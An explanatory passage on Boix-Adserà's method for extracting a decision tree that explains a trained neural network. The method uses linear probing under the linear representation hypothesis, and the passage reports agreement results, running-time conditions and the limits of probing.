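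Whether the tree explains the network depends on a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Each path from the root of a tree corresponds to a combined condition, such as "has no loan and has a sufficient balance". The hypothesis holds if, for every such path, some weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The weights must not be too large, because restricting their size limits how many conditions a network can represent at once.

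The method first tries all conditions on a single feature and uses linear probing to fit a weighted sum of activations to each. It discards the conditions that fit badly, extends the rest by one feature, and repeats. Only a limited number can pass at each stage, which keeps the search manageable. The method then assembles the surviving conditions into the tree that best matches the network's outputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of inputs and the size of the network's representation. For other distributions, the running time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth, so the method is fast only when the tree is shallow.

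Boix-Adserà tested it on networks trained to reproduce random trees, using five trees at each depth from 2 to 5 and 100 possible features. The number of conditions kept at each stage greatly affected the results for the deepest trees.

| Conditions kept at each stage | Agreement with the network at depth 5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 81% |
| 100 | 87% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% to 100% |

Even the most thorough search tried only about 0.02% of the possible conditions. These results support the hypothesis for networks that have learned a small tree, and Boix-Adserà leaves more realistic tests to future work. Boix-Adserà also cites many studies in which trained networks represent meaningful features linearly, but those features are not the paths of a decision tree. A network trained on photographs may not compute anything close to a small tree.

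A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses a condition, only that the condition can be read from the activations. One test, suggested by Hada and colleagues' approach, is to change the activations so that the condition appears false and see whether the network's answer changes as the tree predicts.
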